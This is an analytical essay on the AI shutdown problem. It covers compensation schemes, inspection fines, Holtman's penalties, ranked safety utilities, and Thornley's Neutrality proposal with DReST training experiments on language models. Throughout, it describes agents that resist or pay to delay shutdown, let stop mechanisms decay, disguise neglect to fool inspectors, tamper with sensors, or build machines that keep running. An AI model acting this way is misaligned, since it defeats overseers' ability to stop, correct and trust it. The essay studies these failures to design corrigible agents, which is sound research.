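Harris and Raviv (1979) found that monitoring brings no gain if the person being monitored is risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about the average payoff. A risk-neutral owner doesn't mind bearing the whole risk of loss, and bearing it gives them the right motive to take care.

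The compensated agent is risk-neutral about utility, so the corresponding advice would be to stop compensating it. It would then have a reason to look after its brakes, but also a reason to resist being shut down. The designer needs monitoring because this second motive is unacceptable, a problem insurers don't have.

### Inspecting the switch

By Theorem 4, a fully compensated agent ranks its actions by task value alone. If the shutdown utility includes a penalty for neglect, the compensation grows to cover it, so the penalty has no effect. The penalty has to apply when nobody presses the button.

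Suppose inspectors examine the switch with probability m and fine the agent F units of task utility if they find it neglected. In the running example, upkeep is worth 99 and neglect is worth 100 − m × F, so the agent does the upkeep if

m × F > 1.

If the inspectors come one time in five, any fine above 5 is enough to make the agent maintain the switch. This threshold doesn't depend on q, the chance of a press, so the fine works equally well when presses are rare. The fine also leaves the agent indifferent to the button. With a fine of 10, a neglectful agent expects 98 if nobody presses the button, and its compensation brings it to 98 if somebody does. The fine depends only on the condition of the switch, whereas a premium based on the risk of a press would make the agent resist the button.

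The designer could instead examine the switch after a press, as the insurer did after a theft, and withhold P units of compensation if the agent has neglected it. Neglect is then worth 100 − q × P. P has to exceed 10 if the chance of a press is 10 per cent, and 1,000 if it is 0.1 per cent. A neglectful agent would also have a reason to prevent the press. Late checks are cheap for the insurer because thefts are rare. Presses are rare too, so late checks do little to deter neglect unless P is large.

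Inspectors who find a neglected switch may want to press the button at once, but this can make the fine ineffective. The agent's task value is an average over the cases without a press, so a fine that always comes with a press isn't counted. Suppose the inspectors come one time in five, and press the button nine times out of ten when they find neglect. In 100 cases of neglect, they press in 18 and impose a fine without pressing in 2. Leaving aside presses for other reasons, the agent therefore expects a fine in only 2 of the 82 cases without a press, and the fine has to exceed 41 instead of 5. An agent that calculates its task value with the button held unpressed doesn't ignore the fines that come with a press.

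### Passing the inspection without doing the work

The agent may also be able to make a neglected switch look maintained. Suppose the inspectors still come one time in five, and a disguise takes 0.3 units and fools them nine times out of ten.

| What the agent does | Value with a fine of 10 | Value with a fine of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Maintains the switch | 99 | 99 |
| Neglects it openly | 98 | 92 |
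| Neglects it and disguises this | 99.5 | 98.9 |

A fine of 10 is twice what the simple condition requires, but it leads the agent to disguise the neglect. This is worse for the overseers than open neglect, because they believe the switch works. The fine has to exceed 35 to make upkeep the agent's best choice. In general, the fine multiplied by the chance that inspectors detect the disguised neglect has to exceed what the agent saves by disguising neglect instead of doing the upkeep. If the disguise is perfect and takes less effort than upkeep, no fine is large enough.

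False alarms raise the fine needed to deter disguise. If inspectors wrongly fail one maintained switch in twenty, a fine of 40 lowers the value of upkeep to 98.6, and disguise is again the better choice unless the fine exceeds 70. Because the agent doesn't mind risk, a large enough fine could offset inspection errors, but larger fines give even a careful agent more reason to avoid inspections.

Compensation removes the agent's motive to resist the button but doesn't cover inspections. If the agent can keep the inspectors away for less than 1 unit, it prefers to do that and skip the upkeep, however large the fine. Moving the conflict from the button to the inspection may still be an improvement, because inspectors can vary their methods and come back, whereas a failed emergency stop may leave no second chance.

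### The parts that nobody measures

Inspectors can test brakes, but they can't easily check whether the agent has told its overseers everything they need to know. In 1991, Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom studied jobs that combine measurable and unmeasurable work. If teachers' pay depends on test scores, for example, they have a reason to spend less time on curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure. A stronger reward for the measured work can therefore lead people to do the job worse overall.

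Suppose an agent has a repair robot with 10 spare hours a week. Each hour the robot spends on detailed fault logs is worth 0.03 units to the agent's task, because the logs help the agent find its own mistakes, so the robot spends all 10 hours on them. The overseers also use these logs to decide whether to press the shutdown button. If the designer then rewards brake maintenance with 0.05 units an hour, the robot spends its spare hours on the brakes instead, and the overseers no longer get the logs.

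Holmström and Milgrom conclude that it can be best to offer little or no reward for the measured work, or to divide the job so that different people do the measurable and unmeasurable parts. A designer could similarly have a separate system write the logs. Offering no reward for upkeep is less attractive, because a compensated agent does no upkeep that reduces its task value.

### A penalty for lost abilities

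Holtman adds a penalty for neglect to the task reward. In the simulated car factory, the agent loses 10,000 units if its equipment deteriorates so far that an agent with the goals that apply after the button press could earn less than 5 units. The compensated agent now gives up one car at the third step to save its electric-car production. When it builds a second assembly line, it chooses one that it can stop.

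The penalty also applies in the imagined future that the agent uses to calculate its compensation. It therefore doesn't depend on when people press the button, and gives the agent no reason to lobby. Holtman proposes adding a sixth requirement to the five from Soares and colleagues: the agent should have an incentive to maintain the sensors and actuators needed for a minimally successful shutdown.

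The agent applies the penalty to its own forecast of what it could do after a press, so no inspector is needed. In the running example, a similar rule might penalise the agent heavily whenever the expected score of a stop is below −10. Neglect has an expected score of −100, so the agent avoids it however rare presses are. But the rule sets only a minimum standard. If 4 per cent of stops fail, the expected score is −8, which avoids the penalty, so the agent has no reason to improve its brakes.

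Holtman proves that this agent pursues its task before the press and its new goals afterwards. The proof assumes that one of the agent's best actions always preserves its reward function, and that nothing outside the agent reacts to which reward function it has. The agent in the model also forecasts perfectly. The penalty protects only abilities that the post-press goals reward, so it gives the agent no reason to make the petrol-engine plant stoppable.

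Holtman (2020), in *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, replaces the button with an input terminal, where people can upload a new reward function at any time. They may one day want the factory to make paperclips, so the agent has to stay ready for many possible goals. Its reward becomes

task reward + C₁(V₁) + C₂(V₂) + …,

where V₁ is what the agent could earn if its goal changed to the first one on the designers' list, and C₁ turns a low value into a penalty. The designers can adjust these penalties later through the terminal.

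### Guarding the computer

A separate penalty protects the computer that runs the agent, because the agent might tamper with the computer to fake the production figures. Holtman puts the computer in its own building with 5 metres of mostly empty space around it, and sensors trigger this penalty if a new object enters that space. The designers also cap the reward for cars at twice the expected output and make the penalty large enough to cancel the most the agent could gain.

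For example, suppose the factory makes 10 cars a step, the cap is 20, and each step's reward counts for 10% less than the previous step's. Honest production is then worth 100 in total, and faked production at most 200. A penalty of 200 deters tampering if the agent expects the sensors to catch it more than half the time. Holtman again warns against an arbitrarily large penalty, because an agent that put all its resources into guarding the computer might endanger innocent people.

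The input terminal needs protection too. The agent is indifferent to the signals that reach its computer, but not to the physical terminal, which it may take apart for spare parts. In an earlier paper, Holtman proposes a safety zone that also covers the hardware receiving the stop messages.

This approach depends on sensors. A camera system might detect a robot holding back somebody walking towards the terminal, and the designers could penalise that. But Holtman sees no way to build a sensor that reliably detects manipulation, so a penalty based on sensor readings can't fully protect the overseers' judgement.

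### Care as a constraint

Designers can forbid neglect with a constraint instead of penalising it with a fine. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt propose an agent that maximises its task reward but may choose only plans that meet the three conditions of shutdown instructability: vigilance must be certain, obedience must be certain, and the plan must be cautious.

By Proposition 19, the agent will be shutdown instructable if any plan meets these conditions. This follows directly because the agent can choose only such plans. The vigilance condition rules out the manipulation that utility indifference and causal indifference both allowed. The agent can't choose a plan under which the operator might fail to ask for a necessary shutdown, however much task reward the plan offers, because such an operator isn't vigilant.

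It is hard to know which plans qualify. The agent needs the probability of vigilance and of obedience under every plan, and both vigilance and caution depend on what is good for the human. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that designers who could write down the human's true utility function could just tell the agent to maximise it, so they suggest approximations. AI advisers could debate a plan in front of the human, interpretability tools could look for lies inside the agent, and a penalty for large or irreversible effects could approximate caution. Obedience doesn't depend on human values, but the agent still has to understand what counts as a complete shutdown.

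Certainty is also too strict for real equipment, because if every brake has some chance of failing, no plan meets the obedience condition. A designer could instead allow a small failure rate. The agent would then do just enough upkeep to meet that limit, which avoids the endless rechecking that a very large penalty can cause. In the earlier example where half of all stops fail without upkeep, bringing the failure rate to 1 per cent or less takes 6 units if each unit halves the remaining risk, and 49 units if the benefit declines slowly. A limit of 0.1 per cent would take 9 units in the first case and 499 in the second, and 499 units is more than the whole task is worth.

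### Safety ranked above the task

The version of *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* published in 2026 gives the agent five utilities, in order of importance:

1. **Deference.** The agent scores 1 for waiting for a human's approval and −1 for acting without it or shutting itself down.
2. **Access to the switch.** It loses utility if its action changes the chance that the switch works.
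3. **Truthfulness.** It scores 1 if all its messages are true and −1 otherwise.
4. **Low impact.** It loses utility if its action changes how well various other goals could be achieved.
5. **The task.**

The agent maximises a weighted sum of these, with weights far enough apart that the task can't outweigh the others. If task utility lies between −100 and 100 and the smallest impact penalty is 0.1, low impact has to weigh more than 2,000 times as much as the task. A side effect with a penalty below 0.1 might still be worth causing. The paper therefore suggests rounding every impact penalty up to a minimum step.

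Its first theorem covers a single decision. The best policy is to wait for approval, leave the switch alone, send only true messages, minimise impact and then pursue the task. The theorem requires that the agent be able to predict how each action would affect the switch and what would happen if the agent did nothing. It also requires people to approve or reject every action.

A later theorem extends the guarantee to many steps and to utilities that the agent has learned imperfectly. It assumes that every sub-agent inherits the same five utilities, and requires each safety margin to exceed

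2 × γ / (1 − γ) × (the largest reward possible in one step),

where γ is how much a reward at the next step counts compared with the same reward now. The margin for low impact is smaller than the low-impact weight, while the largest reward is more than 4.5 times that weight. The requirement can therefore hold only if γ is below 0.1. An agent that discounts the next step by more than 90 per cent has little reason to start a long project, so the theorem doesn't cover the ambitious agents for which a shutdown button matters most.

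The switch utility also encourages upkeep less than its rank suggests. It compares the chance that the switch works after the agent's action with the chance if the agent had done nothing, and penalises any difference. This removes the incentive to check the switch endlessly, but it discourages repairs. If a decaying switch would have a 90 per cent chance of working without the agent's help, an agent that repairs it completely scores −0.1, the same as one that lowers the chance to 80 per cent.

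The truthfulness utility has a similar gap. An agent that sends no messages has told no lies, so it gets the full score even if it has noticed a fault. The paper proves that people benefit from the agent on average, but the proof assumes that they will reject harmful actions, and they may need to know about the fault to do that.

### The search for loopholes

All these designs have to answer the objection from Soares and colleagues that a penalty leads the agent to search for loopholes. The disguised switch is a simple example, because the fine gives the agent a reason to pass inspections, which it can do without maintaining the switch.

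Holtman addresses this by adding penalties on top of compensation. An agent that could upload its own reward function might gain an unlimited amount, so it would search very hard for a way around a penalty. Compensation first removes that gain. In the running example, the compensated agent gains nothing by defeating the button and at most 1 unit by neglecting the switch, so it won't spend more than 1 unit looking for a loophole. This makes the search much less dangerous, but the possible gain grows with the size of the agent's operation. If it has 10,000 machines that each need 1 unit of upkeep, a single trick that fools every inspector could be worth almost 10,000 units.

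The penalty for lost abilities avoids part of the objection because it doesn't list forbidden acts. Any act that ruins the agent's ability to pursue its post-press goals triggers the penalty, even one nobody thought of. The loopholes are then in the goals themselves, as the engine plant shows. The agent's forecasts may also be wrong. Holtman imagines an agent that has never learned how the sensors react to a robot covered in pink polka dots. If it mistakenly expects them to miss the robot, the penalty won't stop it from driving the robot into the computer building.

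Constraints and rankings don't stop the agent from searching for plans that exploit an imperfect measure either. If a constrained agent has only an approximate measure of vigilance, it will look for the most rewarding plan that passes by that measure, whether or not the human is really vigilant. Ranking safety above the task prevents the agent from trading a measured violation for task reward, but the agent can still choose the most rewarding action among those that the safety utilities fail to penalise.

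Holtman also suggests a way to expose loopholes early. The designers could build a second, sacrificial safety zone around a simple button, with the same sensors as the computer building. The agent would earn a high reward for pressing the button without setting off the sensors, and pressing it would shut the agent down. An agent that learned to fool the sensors would therefore do so there first. People could then correct the reward function through the input terminal, and compensation would largely remove the agent's reason to resist. This approach depends on people finding the loophole in time, and Holtman warns that they may not always survive discovering it.

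## Agents with no preference about when they stop

Compensation makes stopping equally good for an agent that would otherwise prefer to carry on. The philosopher Elliott Thornley instead proposes training an agent that has no preference about when it stops, so that the designer has nothing to compensate for. The case for this begins with three theorems about agents that do have such a preference.

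### Why patience makes shutdown harder

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) considers an agent that can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent it from being pressed, or try to get it pressed. Thornley's theorems don't assume that the agent maximises expected utility, so they apply more widely than those of Soares and colleagues.

Under the First Theorem, the one Thorstad disputes, an agent will prevent a press of the shutdown button if it prefers the outcome without one, and will cause a press if it prefers the outcome with one. The proof assumes that the agent has no aversion to tampering in itself, thinks at least one step ahead, and prefers better chances of better outcomes.

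The Second Theorem shows how often an agent will have a preference about when it stops. It assumes that the agent's preferences are complete, meaning that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. Suppose an agent can discover from 0 to 5 facts in either a short run or a long one, and prefers more facts to fewer in runs of the same length. If it is indifferent between 3 facts in a short run and 2 in a long run, it must prefer 3 in a long run to 3 in a short one. Each short run can therefore tie with at most one long run. Of the 36 possible pairs of one short run and one long run, at most 6 are ties, so the agent has a preference about when it stops in at least 30.

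The Third Theorem concerns what the agent will give up to control the button. A useful agent has to be patient enough to give up something now for more later, so it can be willing to tamper with the button even though tampering takes time and computing power it could use for its task. Suppose it would rather find 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first, and it expects the button to be pressed at the second step. It can find 50 facts and then stop, or find none while it prevents the press and then find 101. It values finding 50 facts and stopping the same as finding 50 and then none while still running, so it gives up the 50 facts to keep running.

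The more patient an agent is, the more it will give up now to prevent a press. Suppose preventing a press would bring 100 facts later. An agent that wants more than 2 later facts for each one it gives up now will give up almost 50. A more patient agent, which wants only a little more than 1.25, will give up almost 80. A patient agent that prefers stopping to carrying on will similarly give up facts now to cause a press. Designers could make the agent less patient, but that would also make it less useful.

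A designer who wants to be sure that an agent won't tamper has to make it violate at least one of the theorems' conditions. Thornley points out that a compensated agent already violates one, because its preference between two options can depend on what else is available. Thornley's own proposal gives up completeness.

### Indifference and preferential gaps

An agent can lack a preference between two options in two ways. If it is indifferent, any improvement to one option will make it prefer that option. Someone choosing between two envelopes that each hold $3 will take whichever one gains an extra dollar. If the agent has a preferential gap, a small improvement may not create a preference. Someone torn between becoming an accountant or a clown may still be torn after the accountancy firm adds $100 to the salary.

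Compensation aims for indifference, so it has to be exact. A preferential gap leaves room for error.

Thornley's proposal makes use of such gaps. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions that makes up an agent's whole run, and its length is the time until shutdown. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, give the condition, called Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST, in two parts:

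- The agent lacks a preference between every pair of trajectories with different lengths.
- The agent has a preference between many pairs of trajectories with the same length.

"Preference" here refers only to behaviour. An agent prefers one option to another if it always chooses it, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random. If an agent has no preference about when it stops, no bonus is large enough to make it prefer a short trajectory to a long one, or the reverse.

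Thornley argues that an agent that chooses at random between short and long runs need not resist shutdown half the time, because outside simple training environments no action fixes the length of a run. The agent may have to stop early even if it resists, and may run for a long time even if it doesn't. Resisting and not resisting are therefore gambles over the same possible lengths, and a POST agent can firmly prefer one such gamble to another.

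### Ignoring the odds

Thornley next argues that an agent with no preference among several outcomes won't give anything up to change their odds. If an ice-cream seller picks a flavour by spinning a wheel, a customer who has no preference among the flavours won't bribe the seller to rig the wheel. Applied to shutdown, this gives a condition called Neutrality, under which the agent never gives anything up to make shutdown more likely at one time than at another.

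Neutrality doesn't settle choices in which one action is better for a short run and another for a long run. With some further assumptions, Thornley derives a stronger condition, Neutrality+. The agent works out the expected utility of each action given each possible length, and adds these up without weighting them by their probabilities:

score of a = u(a, given length 1) + u(a, given length 2) + …

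In one of Thornley's examples, an agent that wants paperclips can either allow shutdown or give up one paperclip to make an early shutdown less likely.

| | Allow shutdown | Resist shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an early stop | 90% | 10% |
| Paperclips if it stops early | 1 | 0 |
| Paperclips if it stops late | 3 | 2 |
| Average number of paperclips | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Score under Neutrality+ | 4 | 2 |

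An agent that maximises the average number of paperclips resists shutdown, while one that satisfies Neutrality+ allows it. If a late stop brought 1,000 more paperclips under either action, the first agent would have a much stronger reason to resist. The second would compare 1,004 paperclips with 1,002 for a late stop and still allow shutdown.

The agent can also invest for the future. Suppose it can earn $1 now, or nothing now and $3 later if it is still running. Adding the payoff if it stops early to the payoff if it keeps running, earning the dollar now scores 1 + 1 = 2 and investing scores 0 + 3 = 3, so it invests. Designers can rescale the utilities for different run lengths to make the agent plan as though early stops were rare, but it still plans as though it couldn't change how likely they are.

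Neutrality prevents resistance only if resisting has some disadvantage for the agent. Thornley expects that it nearly always will, because resisting takes resources that the agent could use for its goals.

### Carelessness without insurance

This agent receives no indemnity and may lose a great deal by stopping, but it still has no motive to prevent a press. Full insurance removes that motive by reducing the uncovered loss to zero, whereas Neutrality does so by making the agent ignore any fall in the probability of a press.

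Thornley acknowledges that having no preference about when it stops makes an agent reckless. In one example, an agent can earn $1 through honest work or steal $2, and it will earn another $100 if it is still running later. Working leaves a 1 per cent chance of an early shutdown, and stealing leaves a 99 per cent chance. Working brings in $100 on average and stealing only $3, but the agent steals, because stealing brings in $1 more whether it stops early or late. Thornley's reply is that the agent at least lets people shut it down and then retrain it to value honesty, which assumes the shutdown switch works.

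Thornley claims that neutrality has an advantage over compensation for upkeep, because a neutral agent takes early stops into account. The agent therefore has a reason to maintain its brakes, provided that its preferences depend on how well a stop goes.

The signal path is different because Thornley defines shutdown as receiving a particular signal. A trajectory's length depends on when the agent receives that signal, and "never" is one possible length. The definition is meant to leave a rubbish-collecting robot with a reason to wait until the road is clear, because being wrecked by a passing car doesn't count as shutdown. But a broken signal path only makes "never" more likely, and the agent ignores how likely each length is.

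The running example shows the result. The brakes and the signal path again take 1 unit each to maintain. Suppose even a neglected signal path has some chance of working, and the agent gives both lengths equal weight.

| What the agent maintains | Value if no signal arrives | Value if a signal arrives | Score under Neutrality+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes and signal path | 98 | 0 | 98 |
| Brakes only | 99 | 0 | 99 |
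| Signal path only | 99 | −100 | −1 |
| Neither | 100 | −100 | 0 |

The agent maintains its brakes but lets the shutdown signal path decay. Thornley doesn't work through this case, but it follows from Neutrality. A neutral agent never uses resources only to change the odds of running for longer or shorter, and repairing the signal path would do nothing else for it. Nor will it use resources to warn its overseers about a fault if the warning would only make shutdown more likely.

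Thornley leaves repair out of the problem, since an agent can count as "shutdownable" without repairing its button. The later work on POST does consider an agent that builds a paperclip factory on top of its only shutdown button because that is the best site. Thornley suggests installing several independent shutdown mechanisms, since the agent is unlikely to block them all by chance. This protects against accidents of location but not against neglect, because an agent that saves effort by neglecting one signal path can save more by neglecting them all. People would have to maintain the mechanisms themselves, though a neutral agent wouldn't give up anything to stop them. Or designers could reward the agent for upkeep regardless of how long it runs, which would make repairs worthwhile without breaking Neutrality.

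In one respect, Neutrality+ leads to better upkeep than causal indifference. In the earlier fire example, the causally indifferent agent didn't fireproof its brakes because it treated presses as random. A neutral agent considers what the world is probably like if a signal arrives, so it expects a fire nine times in ten. If it gives early stops a weight of 0.1, it gains 0.1 × 0.9 × 200 = 18 units from fireproofing and loses 0.9, so it fireproofs the brakes.

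### Machines that keep running

POST doesn't guarantee that an agent's sub-agents will stop. If building a sub-agent improves the outcome at every length, the agent builds it. Thornley gives several reasons for optimism:

- The easiest way for an AI to make a capable helper is to copy itself, and an exact copy would also be neutral.
- Making a helper that is equally capable but not neutral would probably require a training process, and the agent would face its own problem of getting the helper to do what it wants.
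- People could watch for such training more easily than for every possible form of resistance.
- A neutral agent won't pay to hide what it is doing just to avoid an early shutdown.

These reasons are plausible for advanced AI systems but don't cover simple machines. A paperclip press without a stop receiver isn't a copy of anything, and the agent doesn't have to train it. Suppose a press that stops with the agent makes 10 paperclips if the agent stops early and 100 if it stops late, while a press that can't be stopped makes 100 either way. If the agent's preferences count paperclips made after it stops, the stoppable press totals 110 across the two cases and the unstoppable one 200. If early and late stopping are weighted equally, the agent would give up almost 45 paperclips in each case to have the unstoppable press. A compensated agent would be indifferent between the two presses if they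 were equally good for the task.

The designer could make the agent's preferences ignore everything that happens after it stops. The agent would then gain nothing from a machine that kept running, but it would also have no reason to prevent damage after a stop. To avoid both problems, its preferences must count the damage that machines do after a stop without rewarding their output. The designer would again need something like the shutdown utility that Soares and colleagues assumed somebody could write down.

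### Arranging good news

Because a neutral agent judges each length separately, it can gain by changing which events go with which length. Thornley illustrates this with an agent that has earned $2 and is waiting for a coin toss. After heads, it will earn nothing more and stop late. After tails, it has an 80 per cent chance of stopping early, but will earn another $3 if it doesn't. Before the toss, the agent can build a robot that resists shutdown after tails, reducing the chance of stopping early to 20 per cent.

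The agent gets $2 from an early stop whether or not it builds the robot. Without the robot, most late stops follow heads, so a late stop is worth $2.50 on average. Building the robot makes more late stops follow tails, which raises that average to $3.33. The agent's score rises from 4.50 to 5.33, so it builds the robot if building is free. The agent is therefore willing to arrange resistance in advance, even though it wouldn't resist after seeing the coin.

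Thornley accepts that this is a weakness but expects it to cause little trouble. The agent has to be able to bind itself or another machine beforehand, and doing so uses resources. In this example, a robot that costs $1 isn't worth building, but one that costs less than about 42 cents still is. The agent also chooses the method that uses the fewest resources, and people will probably notice it because hiding it would take extra effort. If that method does happen to be hidden, Thornley expects the agent mostly to arrange its own shutdown after any news except the best.

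Such a commitment is safer than a commitment to resist shutdown, but it could still ruin the task. The protection also depends on the agent's costs. A large project could justify a robot that costs thousands of dollars, and for an agent that already runs many machines, the cheapest commitment may be a line of code that nobody reads.

### Will the gaps last?

Some critics expect a capable agent to get rid of its preferential gaps because they leave it open to bad trades. Suppose the fact-finding agent expects a long run with 3 facts. It has no preference between this and a short run with 3 facts, so it may swap. It also has no preference between the short run and a long run with 2 facts, so it may swap again and end up with one fewer fact than if it had never traded. An agent that foresees this might complete its preferences to protect itself, and the theorems would then apply to it again.

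Thornley replies that the agent can instead make a plan and stick to it, refusing any trade that would leave it worse off than an option it has already given up. Some philosophers call this irrational because it lets past events affect present choices. Thornley answers that an engineer only needs to know whether an agent can behave this way, and it clearly can. The gaps also don't affect decisions outside training, where every action leaves some chance of every length, because Neutrality+ ranks all such gambles.

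But that ranking can also lead to bad trades in another way. A neutral agent may prefer one gamble to another, then reverse its preference when a coin toss might replace either gamble with the same third outcome. This violates independence, a standard axiom of expected utility theory, and might give the agent a reason to change its own preferences in a way that leads it to resist shutdown. Thornley gives the same answer as for the robot: the agent will lose something by changing its preferences, and people will probably notice the easiest way of doing it.

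These replies show that a competent agent can keep the gaps in its preferences. Experiments are needed to find out whether it would keep them through further training that rewards only performance.

### Training agents to choose at random

The training method, Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories or DReST, has an agent repeat the same task many times and pays it less for choosing a length that it has chosen often before. In a task where the agent collects coins, the reward for a coin in round i is

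λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m,

where c is the coin's value, m is the most the agent could collect in a run of the chosen length, a is the number of earlier rounds in which it chose that length, and k is the number of lengths available. The constant λ is between 0 and 1. Dividing by m makes the best short run pay as much as the best long run.

Suppose λ is 0.9 and the agent has chosen the long run in each of its first four rounds. In the fifth, the formula multiplies the reward by 0.81 for another long run and by about 1.23 for a short one. The agent can't remember its earlier choices, so it can't alternate. Its best policy is to choose a length at random and then collect as much as it can.

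In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) trained simple agents in this way to move around a grid, and the agents learned to be both useful and neutral about when they stopped. Cullen and colleagues extended the method to neural networks, which they trained on 976 grids and tested on 200 new ones. Each grid had coins and a button that delayed shutdown. They measured neutrality by how evenly an agent chose between run lengths, with a maximum score of 1 when there were two lengths. They measured usefulness by the share of available coins the agent collected, given the length it had chosen.

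The DReST agents scored 0.75 and 0.77 for neutrality with two standard training algorithms, while ordinary agents scored 0. The DReST agents were also 11 and 18 per cent more useful on the new grids, perhaps because choosing at random kept them from memorising the training grids.

Thorstad objects that technical solutions to the shutdown problem reduce a model's performance. High usefulness scores don't rule this out, because they compare each run only with the best run of the same length. If a short run offers a coin worth 2 and a long run a coin worth 4, a perfectly neutral agent gets the top score but collects 3 on average, a quarter less than an agent that always takes the long run.

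Cullen and colleagues also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on written versions of the task. In 1,000 test prompts, it chose the best long run 436 times and the best short run 564 times, and never chose a worse option. They then added the option of influencing a human overseer to gain more time. A model given ordinary training did this in 91 per cent of cases, compared with 47 per cent for one trained with DReST. But the prompts offered only two options, so a model that had learned only to choose at random would have done this about as often as the DReST model.

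A June 2026 version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* has a better test. The researchers trained two larger language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 2,048 prompts about tasks such as writing a policy memo. After training, both models divided their choices almost equally between short and long runs and nearly always chose the better result for each length. The researchers then gave them 500 prompts in which they could sacrifice some quality to make a late shutdown more likely. In one prompt, the model is drafting a speech that will score 4 if the model stops early and 9 if it stops late. Lowering both scores by one point raises the chance of a late stop from 40 to 70 per cent. This increases the average score from 6 to 6.5, but a neutral agent should refuse the trade.

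| | Qwen before DReST | Qwen after DReST | Llama before DReST | Llama after DReST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of paying to delay shutdown | 62% | 30% | 42% | 23% |
| Share of prompts where paying was the likelier choice | 59% | 1% | 53% | 0% |

Random choice can't explain these results, because it would have kept the average probability near 50 per cent. The training prompts never involved changing the odds of shutdown, so the models had carried over something like Neutrality to a new kind of decision. But Neutrality requires that probability to be zero, and a model that makes sacrifices to change the odds 23 or 30 per cent of the time would often interfere with its shutdown if it had many opportunities. In control tests, Qwen favoured changing the odds when this also improved its work at each length, as it should. Llama was reluctant even then, so it may have learned to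 avoid changing the odds in general.

Neither version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* tests whether a trained agent maintains or repairs a stop mechanism. A small change to the speech prompt would test this by letting the model give up a point to fix a fault that might keep the stop signal from reaching it. A model that refused to make the repair would be perfectly neutral by the measure used in these experiments.
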